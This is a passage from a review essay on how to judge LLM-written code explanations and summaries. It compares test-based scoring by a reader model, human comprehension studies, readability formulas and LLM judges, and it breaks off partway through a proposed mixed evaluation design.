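*Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* presents MetaReJ, which checks the text of explanations more directly. It alters the faulty program and looks for contradictions in the explanation the model then generates for the fix.

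In one case, a Java function returned a stored piece of text without checking that the text existed. A repair system's explanation wrongly identified returning the text as the mistake, although the text is usually the right answer. Its patch was also wrong, yet it passed every available test. MetaReJ rewrote the function in an equivalent form and prompted the system to explain the fix again. The system gave the same reasoning, then rejected that reasoning for the original function. It also accepted an explanation written for a version with a different bug. MetaReJ treated these contradictions as a sign that the first explanation was incorrect.

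The paper's data suggest that checks like this are needed. Human annotators, who took about three minutes per explanation, labelled 1,217 of 1,756 explanations (69.3%) from three repair systems as incorrect. MetaReJ caught 64% of the incorrect ones on average, and 92% of the explanations it flagged were incorrect.

The 92% depends partly on how common errors were in this collection, where 69% of the explanations were incorrect. For the most accurate of the three repair systems, MetaReJ flagged half of the incorrect explanations and 9% of the correct ones. If a better system produced incorrect explanations only a fifth of the time and these rates stayed the same, 58% of the flags would be right.

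A flag from MetaReJ is evidence that an explanation is wrong, but the lack of a flag is much weaker evidence that it is right. MetaReJ missed wrong explanations most often because the model repeated the same wrong explanation every time.

### From a model to a developer

Better tests and controls could fix many of these problems. The harder step is from a model's lift to a developer's benefit.

Models can use details that a person would find tiring to read. Kang and colleagues had different models write AutoCodeSherpa's reports. Reports from gpt-5-mini raised Agentless's rate of plausible patches by 60.7% relative to its rate without reports. Reports from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were half as long on average, raised it by only 11.1%. The shorter reports were also vaguer, and the conditions behind them were less accurate, so length wasn't the only difference. Still, anyone choosing between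 these reports by repair rate would pick the long ones. In Porbeck and colleagues' study, people judged that 42% of the explanations failed on brevity, but brevity was only weakly related to whether the model could fix the bug.

An explanation may also leave out context that a developer needs but a model doesn't. Before AutoCodeSherpa wrote its test for a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, its language model summarised the bug report in preliminary notes: the `evalf` method doesn't recursively evaluate the result of `_imp_`. If that were the whole explanation, a model that had seen a lot of SymPy code in training might need nothing more. A developer new to the library would first have to find out what `_imp_` holds and why its result might need evaluating again. A sentence explaining this could save the developer half an hour without raising the repair score.

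*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) provides some evidence of how far lift depends on what the model already knows. Coding agents tried to repair violations of programming rules, either alone or with findings from an outside source. The findings raised the repair rate for every model, but mainly where the code didn't reveal the rule, as with a project's own conventions. Where the code did reveal the problem, the models repaired 14 or 15 of 15 cases alone, so the findings could help with at most one more. One small model, Haiku, repaired 15 of 15 alone and 11 of 15 with the findings, though a difference of four cases could easily be chance. A person reading the same code might have missed the problem and benefited from the finding.

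Rachum and colleagues argue that an explanation method that doesn't help a coding agent is unlikely to help a person, because the agent reads quite literally, while a method that does help the agent may or may not help a person. This seems too confident, because some of the methods they want to test produce short video clips or maps of the important parts of an image, which a person can take in at a glance and a language model may handle badly. They acknowledge that models read structured text differently than people read pictures. They intend to treat the benchmark as a filter, not a substitute for human studies, until they have compared the agent's results with the judgements of about 12 people.

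An explanation that leads to a successful repair may not help a developer understand the bug. "Change `sorted(scores)` to `sorted(set(scores))`" would probably get the highest possible repair score for the broken `pick`, and it is useful to a developer who only wants the bug gone. But it omits the cause of the failure, which was tied winners, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether another function has the same fault.

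### When the reader is a coding agent

All these objections assume that the explanation is for a person, which may be true less and less often. Kang and colleagues expect coding agents to pass explanations to one another. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey which found that the main users of explanation tools in deployed systems were engineers debugging their models, and argue that coding agents are taking over some of this work.

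If an agent will read the explanation and make the repair, the repair rate directly measures how useful the explanation is. A team choosing between two report formats for its coding agent can try both and keep the one that leads to more correct fixes. This comparison is reliable only if the team tests the agent it will use, on bugs like its own, and checks the fixes with more than the test that exposed the bug.

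People often remain involved, however, usually in a different task from the model's. Kang and colleagues describe a case in which Microsoft's Copilot agent proposed a fix for a public project and the lead developer, not satisfied with the patch alone, asked "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" He was deciding whether to accept an existing repair. An explanation could earn a high repair score and still be poor for reviewing the patch, because the score measures only how well the explanation helps a model write one.

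The result also applies only to the agent tested. If a team switches to a model that can fix the same bugs unaided, none of the explanations will improve its repair rate, including the ones developers still need when reviewing its patches.

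## Do explanations that score well help developers?

Researchers could answer this directly by scoring explanations with a reader model and tests, giving the same explanations to developers, and checking whether the developers worked better with the higher-scoring ones. No known study has done this. Smith and Zilles compared test results with teachers' marks, and Hong and Roth compared people's predictions with those of model judges, but neither measured how well developers did a programming task with the explanations. Porbeck and colleagues measured performance on a repair task, but models rather than developers made the repairs.

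The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments in which developers used summaries or comments that were not scored by regeneration, and from studies of how developers judge code and tests.

### People in place of the reader model

*A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) came closest, because one of its tasks was a regeneration test with people as the readers. Each participant received a Java class for a textbook data structure, such as a linked list, with one method missing. They wrote that method from a description, with the other methods and their summaries for reference, and six to eight hidden tests checked the result. Some participants got summaries written by programmers, and the rest got summaries written by a neural network.

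The researchers didn't run a reader model on the same summaries, and they discuss the coding results only qualitatively. Those results would have been hard to interpret anyway, because all the participants had taken a data structures course. Many could probably write a linked list's methods from memory, just as a reader model can write `is_palindrome` with little help from an explanation. Participants could also submit up to 15 attempts, so they could make up for a poor summary by trying repeatedly.

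The statistical results come from a second task, which tested comprehension. The 45 participants were students and professional developers with less than five years' experience. Each participant saw the full code of ten Java methods, each with a short summary written by either a programmer or the neural network, chosen at random. They answered three questions about each method, such as what would happen if a value changed, and four raters graded the answers from 1 to 5.

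Answers averaged 3.52 with the human-written summaries and 3.40 with the generated ones. If the source of the summary made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.029). The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the calculation treats all 1,100 answers as independent, although participants gave as many as three answers about the same summary. Participants didn't take significantly longer with either kind of summary.

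The gap may be small because the participants could read the code and work out many answers without the summary. Every participant had a summary, so the experiment doesn't show how much either kind helped.

BLEU and ROUGE scores didn't correlate with how well participants answered. Tests could add information that these scores miss, as one of the paper's examples shows. A programmer had summarised a method called `copy` as "begin UML doc". The network's summary, "copy the contents of this entry into another", got a BLEU score of 0, but Stapleton and colleagues suggest that a new developer might find it more illuminating.

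But the network's summary has the direction backwards, because the method copies another entry's contents into this one. A reader model that followed the summary literally would write code that failed the tests, so a test-based score could catch an error that the researchers seem to have missed. The programmer's summary would fail too, because it leaves out what the method does, although a developer might learn something from it about what the method is for.

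The participants rated each summary's quality from 1 to 5. Their ratings did not correlate with how well they answered the questions, so the ratings were no better than BLEU at predicting performance. The researchers also found no evidence that participants rated human-written and generated summaries differently.

The advantage found for human-written summaries is probably out of date, since the 2020 network could produce sentences like "sorts the receiver according to the order of the order by the". In *COMCAT* (2024), 15 students and 15 professionals did comprehension and debugging tasks with comments from either developers or a newer system, and correctness was 12% better with the generated comments. The finding that BLEU didn't predict developers' performance is more relevant here. Test-based scores might still predict it, because tests check behaviour while BLEU checks wording. But Stapleton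 and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had thoroughly measured how generated comments affect comprehension, even though researchers were already using BLEU to compare systems. Similarly, researchers now use test-based scores to compare systems, with little study of how the explanations affect developers' comprehension.

### Helpful for which task?

*Task-Driven Software Summarization* (Binkley, Lawrie and colleagues, 2013) argued that researchers should ask whether a summary is useful rather than whether it is good, and that usefulness has to be judged for a particular task. Most studies at the time asked programmers whether a summary was readable or had some other desirable quality.

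They illustrate this with a method from JabRef, a program for managing references. The method stores a pair of positions under a tag and creates a new list if the tag doesn't have one yet. A developer who wants to reuse the method needs to know that it creates lists of position pairs for each tag. A tester would benefit more from advice to call it twice with the same tag, so that the first call finds no list and the second finds one.

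The advice for testers doesn't mention positions at all, so a reader model given only that advice would have little chance of rebuilding the method. The advice would therefore score near zero, even though it might be exactly what a tester needs.

Binkley and colleagues also ran a small pilot study at a workshop. Pairs of participants summarized two classes from jEdit, a text editor, writing one version for a reuser and another for a tester. The researchers compared the wording of eight summaries. In five of six comparisons across the two classes, summaries for the same kind of reader were more alike than summaries for different kinds. This is weak evidence, since six coin tosses would give five or more heads about 11% of the time. Two summaries of the same class by the same pair were much more alike than summaries of different classes, even though they were for different readers. The pilot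 also didn't test whether a tester works better with a summary written for testers.

The choice of task also affects how far to trust a comprehension experiment. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) compared students' results on common comprehension measures with expert software engineers' judgements of the same code. The most reliable measures were time and tasks that require reasoning about what the code does. Tasks about syntax were unreliable.

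Stapleton and colleagues mixed easy and harder questions. One of their eight types of question asked for a function's arguments, which a participant could copy from the first line of the code without reading the summary. Another asked how to tell whether the function had worked correctly, which takes much more understanding. The easy questions could have hidden part of a summary's effect. However, time was one of the reliable measures in the 2026 study, and it showed no advantage for human-written summaries.

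A test-based score could predict developers' performance in one experiment but not in another, even with the same explanations and developers, because the tasks differ.

### Do comments with exactly the right meaning help?

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment that came close to varying behavioural alignment itself. Its assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a condition is false, checked a function's result.

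The 86 participants were Python programmers, about two thirds of them professionals. They saw functions from HumanEval, each with its docstring and an assertion that a language model had written, and judged whether the assertion was correct for the function. Some assertions came with a comment that explained them. For example, the function `common` returns the items that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. A correct assertion checks all three conditions, and the experiment used four kinds of comment to describe it:

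| Comment | Compared with the assertion | Conditions it describes for `common` |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Has the same meaning | Every item is in both lists, the result is sorted, and no item repeats |
| Over-specified | Adds a condition | The same three, and every item occurs exactly once in each list |
| Under-specified | Omits a condition | Every item is in both lists, and the result is sorted |
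| Incorrect | Adds and omits conditions | The result contains every item that the lists share |

A comment counted as exact if code translated literally from it would accept and reject the same results as the assertion. If a reader model translated the comments perfectly and the tests were thorough, every exact comment would get full marks and the others would lose some.

Even the exact comments didn't significantly improve the programmers' judgements compared with no comment. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit of several percentage points, since it had only about 140 judgements per condition. But the programmers also took longer with an exact comment, about 115 seconds compared with 94 without one.

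Comment quality did make some difference. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037). The researchers found no such drop for over-specified or incorrect comments. They also didn't adjust for making several comparisons, so the 42% result is tentative. Accuracy was also lower with under-specified comments (54.3%) than with no comment (62.7%), but Kaufman and Murali call that difference anecdotal.

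If the result holds, a good test-based score could help researchers reject comments that mislead programmers, even if it can't identify comments that help. But the tests would have to include repeated items. Otherwise the under-specified comment on `common` would get full marks, as Explanation B did without the tie tests.

Exact comments might help more in other settings, for two reasons. The programmers already had the code and the docstring, so the comment may have added little. The comment also described the assertion, not the function. When the assertion was wrong, an exact comment described an incorrect check, and the programmer still had to notice that the check didn't match the docstring. A comment that describes a long, unfamiliar function without a docstring could save its reader much more work.

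### Do models and developers understand the same code?

A reader model's success would be better evidence about developers if models and developers found the same things easy or hard. Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) tested this for code, but not for explanations, in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*.

Rong and colleagues used data from an earlier study, in which 63 students and professional developers made 444 evaluations of Java code. The participants first said whether they understood a piece of code, then answered questions about it. Rong and colleagues counted a participant as understanding the code if at least half of the answers were correct. They gave the same questions to nine language models. They also estimated the models' understanding in other ways, such as by asking a model for many summaries of the same code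 and measuring how closely these matched a stronger model's summary.

The paper concludes that the models' understanding aligns partly with that of people in general and strongly with that of professional developers. The second claim rests partly on F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. Several models had an F1 of 72.6% for readers in general and 86.4% for professionals.

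The F1 score for readers in general is no better than that of a method that labels all code as understandable. People had understood the code in about 57% of the cases in this comparison, so that method would find every true positive and be right 57% of the time, for an F1 of about 72.6%. It would score 86.4% if professionals had understood the code about 76% of the time. The higher F1 for professionals may therefore mean only that they understood more of the code.

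Another measure, AUC, avoids this problem. It is the chance that the model scores a piece of code people understood higher than one they didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the models answered the same questions as the participants, AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.59 for readers in general. For professionals, the method that compared summaries reached 0.59 to 0.71, depending on the model. These are the best values across a range of settings, so some may be high by chance, but they suggest a modest link between what models and professionals understand. The values for undergraduate and master's students stayed near 0.5.

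Telling a model to act as a student or a senior engineer didn't reliably bring its results closer to that group's. Researchers therefore can't assume that a reader model prompted to read like a beginner will find an explanation as hard as a beginner would. All nine models, including GPT-4o, are fairly old, and newer ones might give different results. A stronger model could be a worse stand-in for a beginner, because it would understand more of the things that confuse beginners.

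### Can something that fails its tests still help?

A score can also be too low. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) studied this with generated programs in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*. Forty-nine professional programmers at a large technology company took part, and the analysis covers 46 of them. For each task, participants saw a HumanEval problem, its tests, a correct solution and a program from one of five models. They rated how accurate the program was, how useful it would be as a starting point, and how much work it would take to fix.

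Programmers rated 42% of the programs that failed their tests as at least "somewhat useful". For example, one program for counting even and odd numbers failed but needed only a call to `abs`, which removes a minus sign. Ratings of usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with ratings of how little work the program needed, and 0.87 with ratings of accuracy. A pass was a much better guide to usefulness than a failure, because only 3% of the programs that passed were rated below "somewhat useful".

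The 42% isn't an estimate of how often failed programs are useful in ordinary work, because the sample gave extra weight to failed programs that closely resembled the correct solution, which are often easy to fix. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study cases where tests and similarity to the solution disagreed, so they chose two thirds of their problems from these cases, which made up about 30% of all cases for their largest model.

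An explanation that narrowly fails an all-or-nothing score may still be useful. For example, a developer whose data never contains ties could use Explanation B without any trouble. Dibia and colleagues found that combining test results with similarity to the solution gave a score that correlated 14% more strongly with programmers' ratings of usefulness.

But a wrong explanation is riskier than a failed program. A developer can run a failed program, see the error and fix it. The participants also had the correct solution in front of them, so they could see what needed fixing. A developer who reads a wrong explanation usually has no correct one to compare it with and may believe it. If Explanation B leads someone to expect 9 from [9, 9, 5], the misunderstanding could cause a fault in a different part of the program, where its source would be hard to find. A low score is therefore a stronger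 reason for caution with an explanation than with a program.

### Do developers know when an explanation has helped?

Dibia and colleagues asked programmers for their opinions about usefulness, but none of the programmers fixed the code. Many studies of explanations also rely on ratings, because they are much quicker to collect than results from a task. But a rating is also a proxy for usefulness, and it can be wrong in a different way from a test-based score.

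In the data that Rong and colleagues used, participants said they understood the code in 69.5% of evaluations but answered at least half of the questions correctly in only 50.2%. So in at least 19% of evaluations, they said they understood the code but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. They had nothing misleading to read, and a plausible but faulty explanation could widen this gap between perceived and actual understanding.

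Kaufman and Murali found that programmers were more confident in their judgements with under-specified comments than with no comment. Their average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99, a statistically significant difference. Their accuracy was no better and may have been worse. If the researchers had asked only about confidence, they might have concluded that the under-specified comments helped.

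The programmers were also poor at noticing errors. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence in both cases. For `common`, 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it, while only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect assertion kept repeated items from the first list, so it would raise an error on some correct results. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do better.

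Readers can catch an error when they can see the evidence. In *Understanding on the Edge*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) asked 27 software professionals, about half of them researchers, to rate 20 GPT-4.1 explanations of boundary tests for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness. A boundary test uses two similar inputs that a program treats differently. For example, an email address with one dot between two letters is valid, but the same address with two dots in a row is not. Of the ratings, 63.5% were positive and 17% were negative.

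One explanation of a program that writes dates claimed that going from year 199 to year 200 changes the year in the output from three digits to four, but both years had four digits in the outputs, "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05". Participants gave the explanation a median usefulness rating of 2 out of 5, well below the usual level. They could see both dates next to it, so the mistake was easy to spot.

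A reader who lacks that evidence may be more trusting. In interviews after the survey, one participant said that even simple clarifications could build confidence when the topic was less familiar. Another warned that people might attend only to what an explanation covers and stop drawing their own conclusions. Developers most need explanations of unfamiliar code, but they are also least able to judge those explanations.

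The positive ratings also don't show that the explanations improved anyone's testing. The survey defined a useful explanation as one that "adds value", and the participants didn't use the explanations to write tests or find faults. Akbarova and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been impressed that a tool had found the boundaries, whatever they thought of the explanations.

Ratings can also go up because a text is pleasant to read. Kaufman and Murali cite an experiment by Börstler and Paech in which comments that added information, such as the code's purpose, made the code more readable but didn't necessarily improve comprehension.

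Self-ratings can reflect comprehension. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants rated how well they understood code they had written themselves or produced with a language model. The researchers measured comprehension mainly by the time spent on each mutation, and participants who gave higher ratings tended to spend less time. Working on the code may have given participants a better idea of what they understood than reading alone would have.

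Asking developers to rate an explanation only after they have used it may not be enough to get accurate ratings. Stapleton and colleagues' participants rated the summaries after answering questions about the code, and their ratings still didn't match their results. They didn't find out which answers were wrong, so a summary that had misled them could still have seemed helpful.

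## Can readability and usefulness be measured at scale?

Timing developers on a real task is the most direct way to measure usefulness, but few research groups have the resources to do it for thousands of explanations. They usually use less demanding methods instead, such as tests, a readability formula, or ratings from language models or people.

If three people each spend five minutes rating each of 500 explanations, the work takes 500 × 3 × 5 = 7,500 minutes, or 125 hours. This costs about $2,060 at $16.50 an hour, the rate for raters in *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of general explanations. It costs $7,500 at the $60 an hour that Haque and colleagues paid professional programmers. Raters may work faster. Those programmers averaged one minute per function, which would cut the total to 25 hours.

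Timed tasks cost far more. If each task takes 20 minutes, and three developers do it with the explanation and three without, 500 explanations require 1,000 hours, or $60,000 at the programmers' rate. Three developers per condition would still be too few to show whether any single explanation helped.

Models are much cheaper than human raters. *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (Robinson and Kummerfeld, 2025) reports that Claude's ratings cost 2.4 cents per summary, so 500 ratings would cost $12. If a reader model wrote 20 programs from each of 500 explanations, also at 2.4 cents per program, the total would be $240.

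| Method | Rough cost for 500 explanations | Repeatability | What it covers | Known biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $240, plus any tests that someone has to write | Changes with the reader model and its sampling | Accuracy about tested behaviour | Rewards line-by-line detail; the reader may guess from names |
| Readability formula | Almost nothing | Exact | Length of words and sentences | Penalises long technical terms; rewards short, choppy sentences |
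| Model judge | $12 | Changes with the model and the prompt | Any quality in theory, but mostly content in practice | May overrate some writers; overlooks errors that running code would expose |
| Human ratings | $2,060 to $7,500 | Depends on the raters and their guidelines | Opinions about readability and usefulness | People can feel helped when they weren't |
| Timed developer tasks | $60,000 | Changes with the developers and the task | Usefulness for that task | Prior knowledge can hide the effect |

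### The same number or the right number?

A measurement is reproducible if repeating it gives the same number. It is valid if the number reflects the quality researchers want to measure. A readability formula is reproducible because it always gives the same text the same score, but that score may have little to do with how easily a developer can read the text.

Test-based scores can vary between runs because the reader model may write a different program each time. Even if the model always chooses its most probable next word, its output can change with the hardware and numerical precision, according to work cited in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026).

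A new version of the reader model can change the score much more. In the repository test by Bae and colleagues, one reader's pass rate was almost twice another's with the same documentation. If a company retires the reader model, other researchers can still check the published score by rerunning the tests on saved programs, but without the model they can't score a new explanation on the same scale.

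Human raters disagree too, although clear instructions help. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues examined an older set of developers' ratings of code summaries. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only about 0.2 for content. When they collected new ratings with clear guidelines for each score, alpha rose to between 0.56 and 0.81, though some of this improvement may have come from using different summaries and more experienced raters. Agreement among raters also can't show that the explanations they prefer help anyone, and Stapleton and colleagues found no link between participants' ratings and their performance.

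### What do readability formulas count?

The Flesch Reading Ease score, one of the best-known formulas, depends on two averages:

$$206.835 - 1.015\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}\right) - 84.6\left(\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

Higher scores mean easier text. The formula gives these scores to three of the accurate explanations of `retry_delay`, with numbers counted as they are spoken:

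| Explanation | Reading Ease |
|---|---|
| "Returns how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed request: 1 for attempt 0, doubling with each attempt, up to 60." | 54 |
| "Capped exponential backoff in seconds, with base 2, a cap of 60 and attempts numbered from 0." | 60 |
| "Never above 60. Doubles with each attempt. Is 1 for attempt 0. This is how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed request." | 70 |

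The explanation in the most awkward order gets the best score because it has four short sentences. The first explanation gets the worst score, although a beginner would probably find it the easiest. Replacing "doubling" with "halving" makes it false without changing its score, because both words have two syllables. Shuffling the words within each sentence wouldn't change the score either.

Readability formulas do reflect, to some extent, the education level a text is written for. Joshi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer 13,392 "why" questions, such as why the sky is blue, for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. The average Reading Ease score fell from 53.8 for the elementary explanations to 45.5 for high school and 34.7 for graduate school. The scores also correlated with human raters' judgments of which level each explanation suited.

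But the scores for different audiences overlapped heavily, with a standard deviation of about 14 points at every level. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen elementary explanation would score as easier than a randomly chosen high school one only about 66% of the time. When Joshi and colleagues converted the scores to school grades, most explanations for all three audiences fell between high school and college.

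Human raters saw a similar problem. They judged explanations for 400 of the questions without knowing the intended audience, and chose the right level only about half the time. For 40 questions, the researchers also found explanations on the web for each audience, and raters matched 79% of those to the right level. So the formula correctly showed that GPT-4 hadn't adapted its explanations very well, but it gave little information about any particular explanation.

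In a second experiment, adults said whether an explanation taught them something new that connected with what they already knew. The answer depends on the reader, but a formula gives a text the same score for everyone. This matters for code because developers know different things. A formula penalises "initialization" for its six syllables, although almost every programmer knows the word, and doesn't penalise "monad", which has two syllables but is unfamiliar to many programmers.

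*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared eight formulas with people's judgements of how readable summaries were. Six had correlations below 0.3, and Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which uses the same two averages as Reading Ease, had a correlation of 0.16. Many of the formulas gave one summary a poor score, probably because it contained medical terms such as "acute respiratory distress syndrome". All five language models tested as judges did better than every formula, and the paper advises against using formulas at all.

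*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) found larger correlations for Reading Ease, between 0.32 and 0.58 in size across five datasets, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the texts. Metrics based on language models did better, with correlations of up to 0.73. However, one model meant to rate readability matched people's judgements of readability less closely than the best formulas did. A related model that rated professionalism matched those judgements better than the readability model, so a metric's name is poor evidence of what it measures.

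### How well do model judges agree with people?

Robinson and Kummerfeld tested perhaps the simplest kind of model judge. They gave a language model some code and asked it to rate a one-line summary, then compared its ratings with scores that developers had given in an earlier study. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rank everything in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Claude's correlation with the developers' overall scores was 0.47, compared with 0.28 for BLEU. The best metric based on similarity of meaning reached 0.43, which wasn't statistically significantly different from Claude's result.

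Claude did almost as well without a reference summary (0.46), so a team could use it to look for poor documentation in an existing project.

The correlation of 0.47 may be low partly because the developers' scores were noisy. The scores came from the older collection that Crupi and colleagues examined, which has 6,253 evaluations of 2,292 summaries by 226 developers. Crupi and colleagues reported an alpha of about 0.2 for the content scores. If the overall scores were equally noisy, a rough calculation suggests that a perfect metric would have correlated with their averages at only about 0.64.

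A more serious problem for measuring readability is that the judge barely distinguished one quality from another. Robinson and Kummerfeld asked it to rate the conciseness of another set of summaries, which people had rated for several qualities. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with people's conciseness ratings, but 0.59 with their ratings of whether the summary contained the important information, so they would be a poor measure of conciseness. In one case, the judge gave a low conciseness rating on the grounds that the summary was inaccurate.

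Claude also gave its own summaries the highest possible rating 92.7% of the time. People hadn't rated those summaries, so this could reflect either bias or good summaries. The GPT judge, by contrast, rated the systems that used GPT-4 lowest. Robinson and Kummerfeld found almost no preference for longer summaries, though model judges commonly have that bias on other tasks.

Crupi and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison using newer summaries and more careful human ratings. Nine people with a background in code summarization rated 1,163 summaries of 198 Java and Python functions, with three raters per summary. The table shows alpha for the agreement among these raters, then for the agreement between GPT-4-turbo and their median rating.

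| Quality | People, Java | People, Python | GPT-4-turbo, Java | GPT-4-turbo, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

GPT-4-turbo was best at judging content adequacy, which is how much of the code's information a summary covers and which tests already partly measure. It was worse at judging conciseness and understandability, the qualities researchers most need a judge for because tests don't measure them. Crupi and colleagues call GPT-4-turbo a reliable judge of summary quality, but that overstates how well it judges understandability, especially in Java. Newer models may do better. The smaller Code Llama models in the same study were useless as judges, with agreement mostly near or below zero.

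GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the human raters also depended on the prompt. When the researchers gave it the same guidelines as the raters, agreement on conciseness fell from 0.40 to 0.20 for Java and from 0.36 to 0.03 for Python. The figures in the table come from the prompt that produced the highest overall agreement, so they may be slightly optimistic.

A model judge that overrates some writers more than others can distort comparisons between them, even when its agreement with people seems reasonable. People rated human-written Java summaries 3.71 out of 5 on average for fluency and understandability and GPT-4-turbo's summaries 4.82, a gap of 1.11 points. As a judge, GPT-4-turbo rated the human-written summaries 0.76 points higher than people did and its own 0.18 points higher, which shrank the gap to 0.53 points. This bias favoured the human writers, so testing only for self-preference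 would have missed it.

### A validation that never checked accuracy

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation*, tried more thoroughly to validate a judge. Their system, CodeDoc, writes documentation for functions and classes. GPT-5-mini rates each document from 1 to 5 on criteria the researchers drew from an international documentation standard and GitHub's style guide.

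They first checked whether the ratings fell when documentation got worse. They took long files from the official documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and hid 20%, 40% or 60% of the text at random. The average rating fell at each step.

They then compared the judge's ratings with those of three graduate students. For each of 45 functions from three projects, the students rated one document by CodeDoc and one by another system. The judge's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the students' average ratings. Assuming the 45 functions are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 0.54 to 0.84.

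Finally, they gave the same documents to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its ratings correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.85, and both models preferred CodeDoc by about half a point, as the students did.

These results are good evidence that the judge can detect missing text and that its judgments broadly match the students' preferences, but much weaker evidence that it measures whether documentation is good for developers. The criteria in the international standard include conciseness, but also font size, full-text search and copyright notices, which have little to do with whether a function's description is readable. None of the listed criteria covers accuracy, and the judge's prompt contains the document but not the source code.

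The judge therefore had no direct way to notice a false statement about what a function does. Hiding text didn't test for this, because it makes documentation incomplete rather than false. If "doubling" became "halving" in the explanation of `retry_delay`, the text would be just as complete, concise and well organised, and two judges that never see the code could agree perfectly on its rating despite the error.

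Han and colleagues also gave CodeDoc the criteria to follow, then let it revise each document using the judge's feedback. They argue that any resulting score inflation affects all the systems equally, because the judge rated them all on the same criteria. This is unconvincing, because only CodeDoc had the criteria when it wrote. The students' preference for CodeDoc makes it less likely that its advantage came entirely from inflation, but they also rated the documents on criteria that CodeDoc had tried to meet.

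### Why do judges and tests miss different errors?

Fetanat's study shows how much a judge can miss even when it is given the code. The study concerns judges of programs rather than explanations, but the difficulty is similar, because both must assess correctness without running the code.

Fetanat repeated an earlier evaluation of three versions of a small Qwen model on 421 Python problems. One was the original model, and the other two had been trained further, one with rewards from tests and the other with rewards from a model judge. The share of the judge-trained version's answers that were empty or invalid Python rose from 0.42% in the first evaluation to 66.90% in the repeat. The usual fault was an unmatched closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. The original model's answers hardly changed, and Fetanat couldn't find out what had gone wrong with the trained versions.

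A larger Qwen model judged the answers. Its pass@32 is the estimated chance that it approves at least one of 32 answers to a problem. This fell only from 96.67% to 93.95% for the judge-trained version. With 128 answers per problem, the judge approved at least one answer for 96.44% of problems, but only 28.27% of problems had an answer that passed the tests. Anyone who repeated the evaluation and looked only at the judge's score would have thought the evaluation had reproduced well.

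Counting any approved answer as a success hid much of the damage. With one answer per problem, the judge scored the damaged model 16 percentage points below the original, not far from the 22-point gap on the tests. Still, the judge approved 60.56% of the invalid answers and 83.35% of the valid ones. No invalid answer from any version passed the tests.

Crupi and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-4-turbo, which accepted half of the incorrect Java functions it judged. They then made small changes that introduced errors into functions it had correctly accepted, and it rejected at least 88% of these altered versions. But when they rewrote the same functions without changing their behaviour, it also rejected 21% of the Java versions and 36% of the Python ones, so it was partly reacting to unfamiliar code rather than to errors.

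Tests expose these errors because their results depend on what a program does. An extra bracket stops the whole program, even if the rest looks sensible. If an explanation of `retry_delay` gives the maximum wait as 50 seconds, a reader model that follows it will write a function that fails any test expecting 60. A judge has to notice the wrong number, which is easy to miss when the explanation is otherwise clear and correct, and impossible to detect if the judge sees only the explanation.

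A judge has the advantage over tests when the fault doesn't affect the program's output. A repetitive or badly ordered explanation can still lead to perfect code, but a judge can detect both faults. A judge can also detect that an explanation never gives the function's purpose.

Tests can also reject correct code. In Fetanat's study, the prompts for one set of problems left out the function name the tests expected, so a correct function with a different name could fail. When Fetanat included the names in a separate run, the original model's pass@128 on these problems rose from 12.45% to 79.38%. A judge that read the code could have accepted a sensible function regardless of its name.

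The two methods have different weaknesses, so researchers can use their disagreements to decide what to check. If a judge gives a high rating to an explanation that fails the tests, the explanation may contain a plausible error, or the tests may be wrong. If an explanation passes the tests but gets a low rating, it may be accurate but hard to read.

Agreement between tests and a judge is less informative, because both can miss the same error. Suppose an explanation claims that `retry_delay` caps the delay at 60 seconds because the server closes idle connections after a minute. If the programmer chose 60 for no particular reason, the claim is false, but neither a test of the function nor a judge that sees only the function can show that.

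### Testing everything and asking people about a sample

A mixed design applies automated methods to every explanation and has people judge a few. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about evaluating explanations, mostly of images or text. Those in industry said they almost always defaulted to automated judges because human ratings took too long. One professor described using a mixed design that compared human ratings for a small subset with automated scores for the whole dataset. Another participant said his team usually looked at a sample of examples, but called this "not very satisfactory".

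For the study with 500 explanations, the design could work like this:

1. A reader model writes several programs from every explanation, and tests check them.
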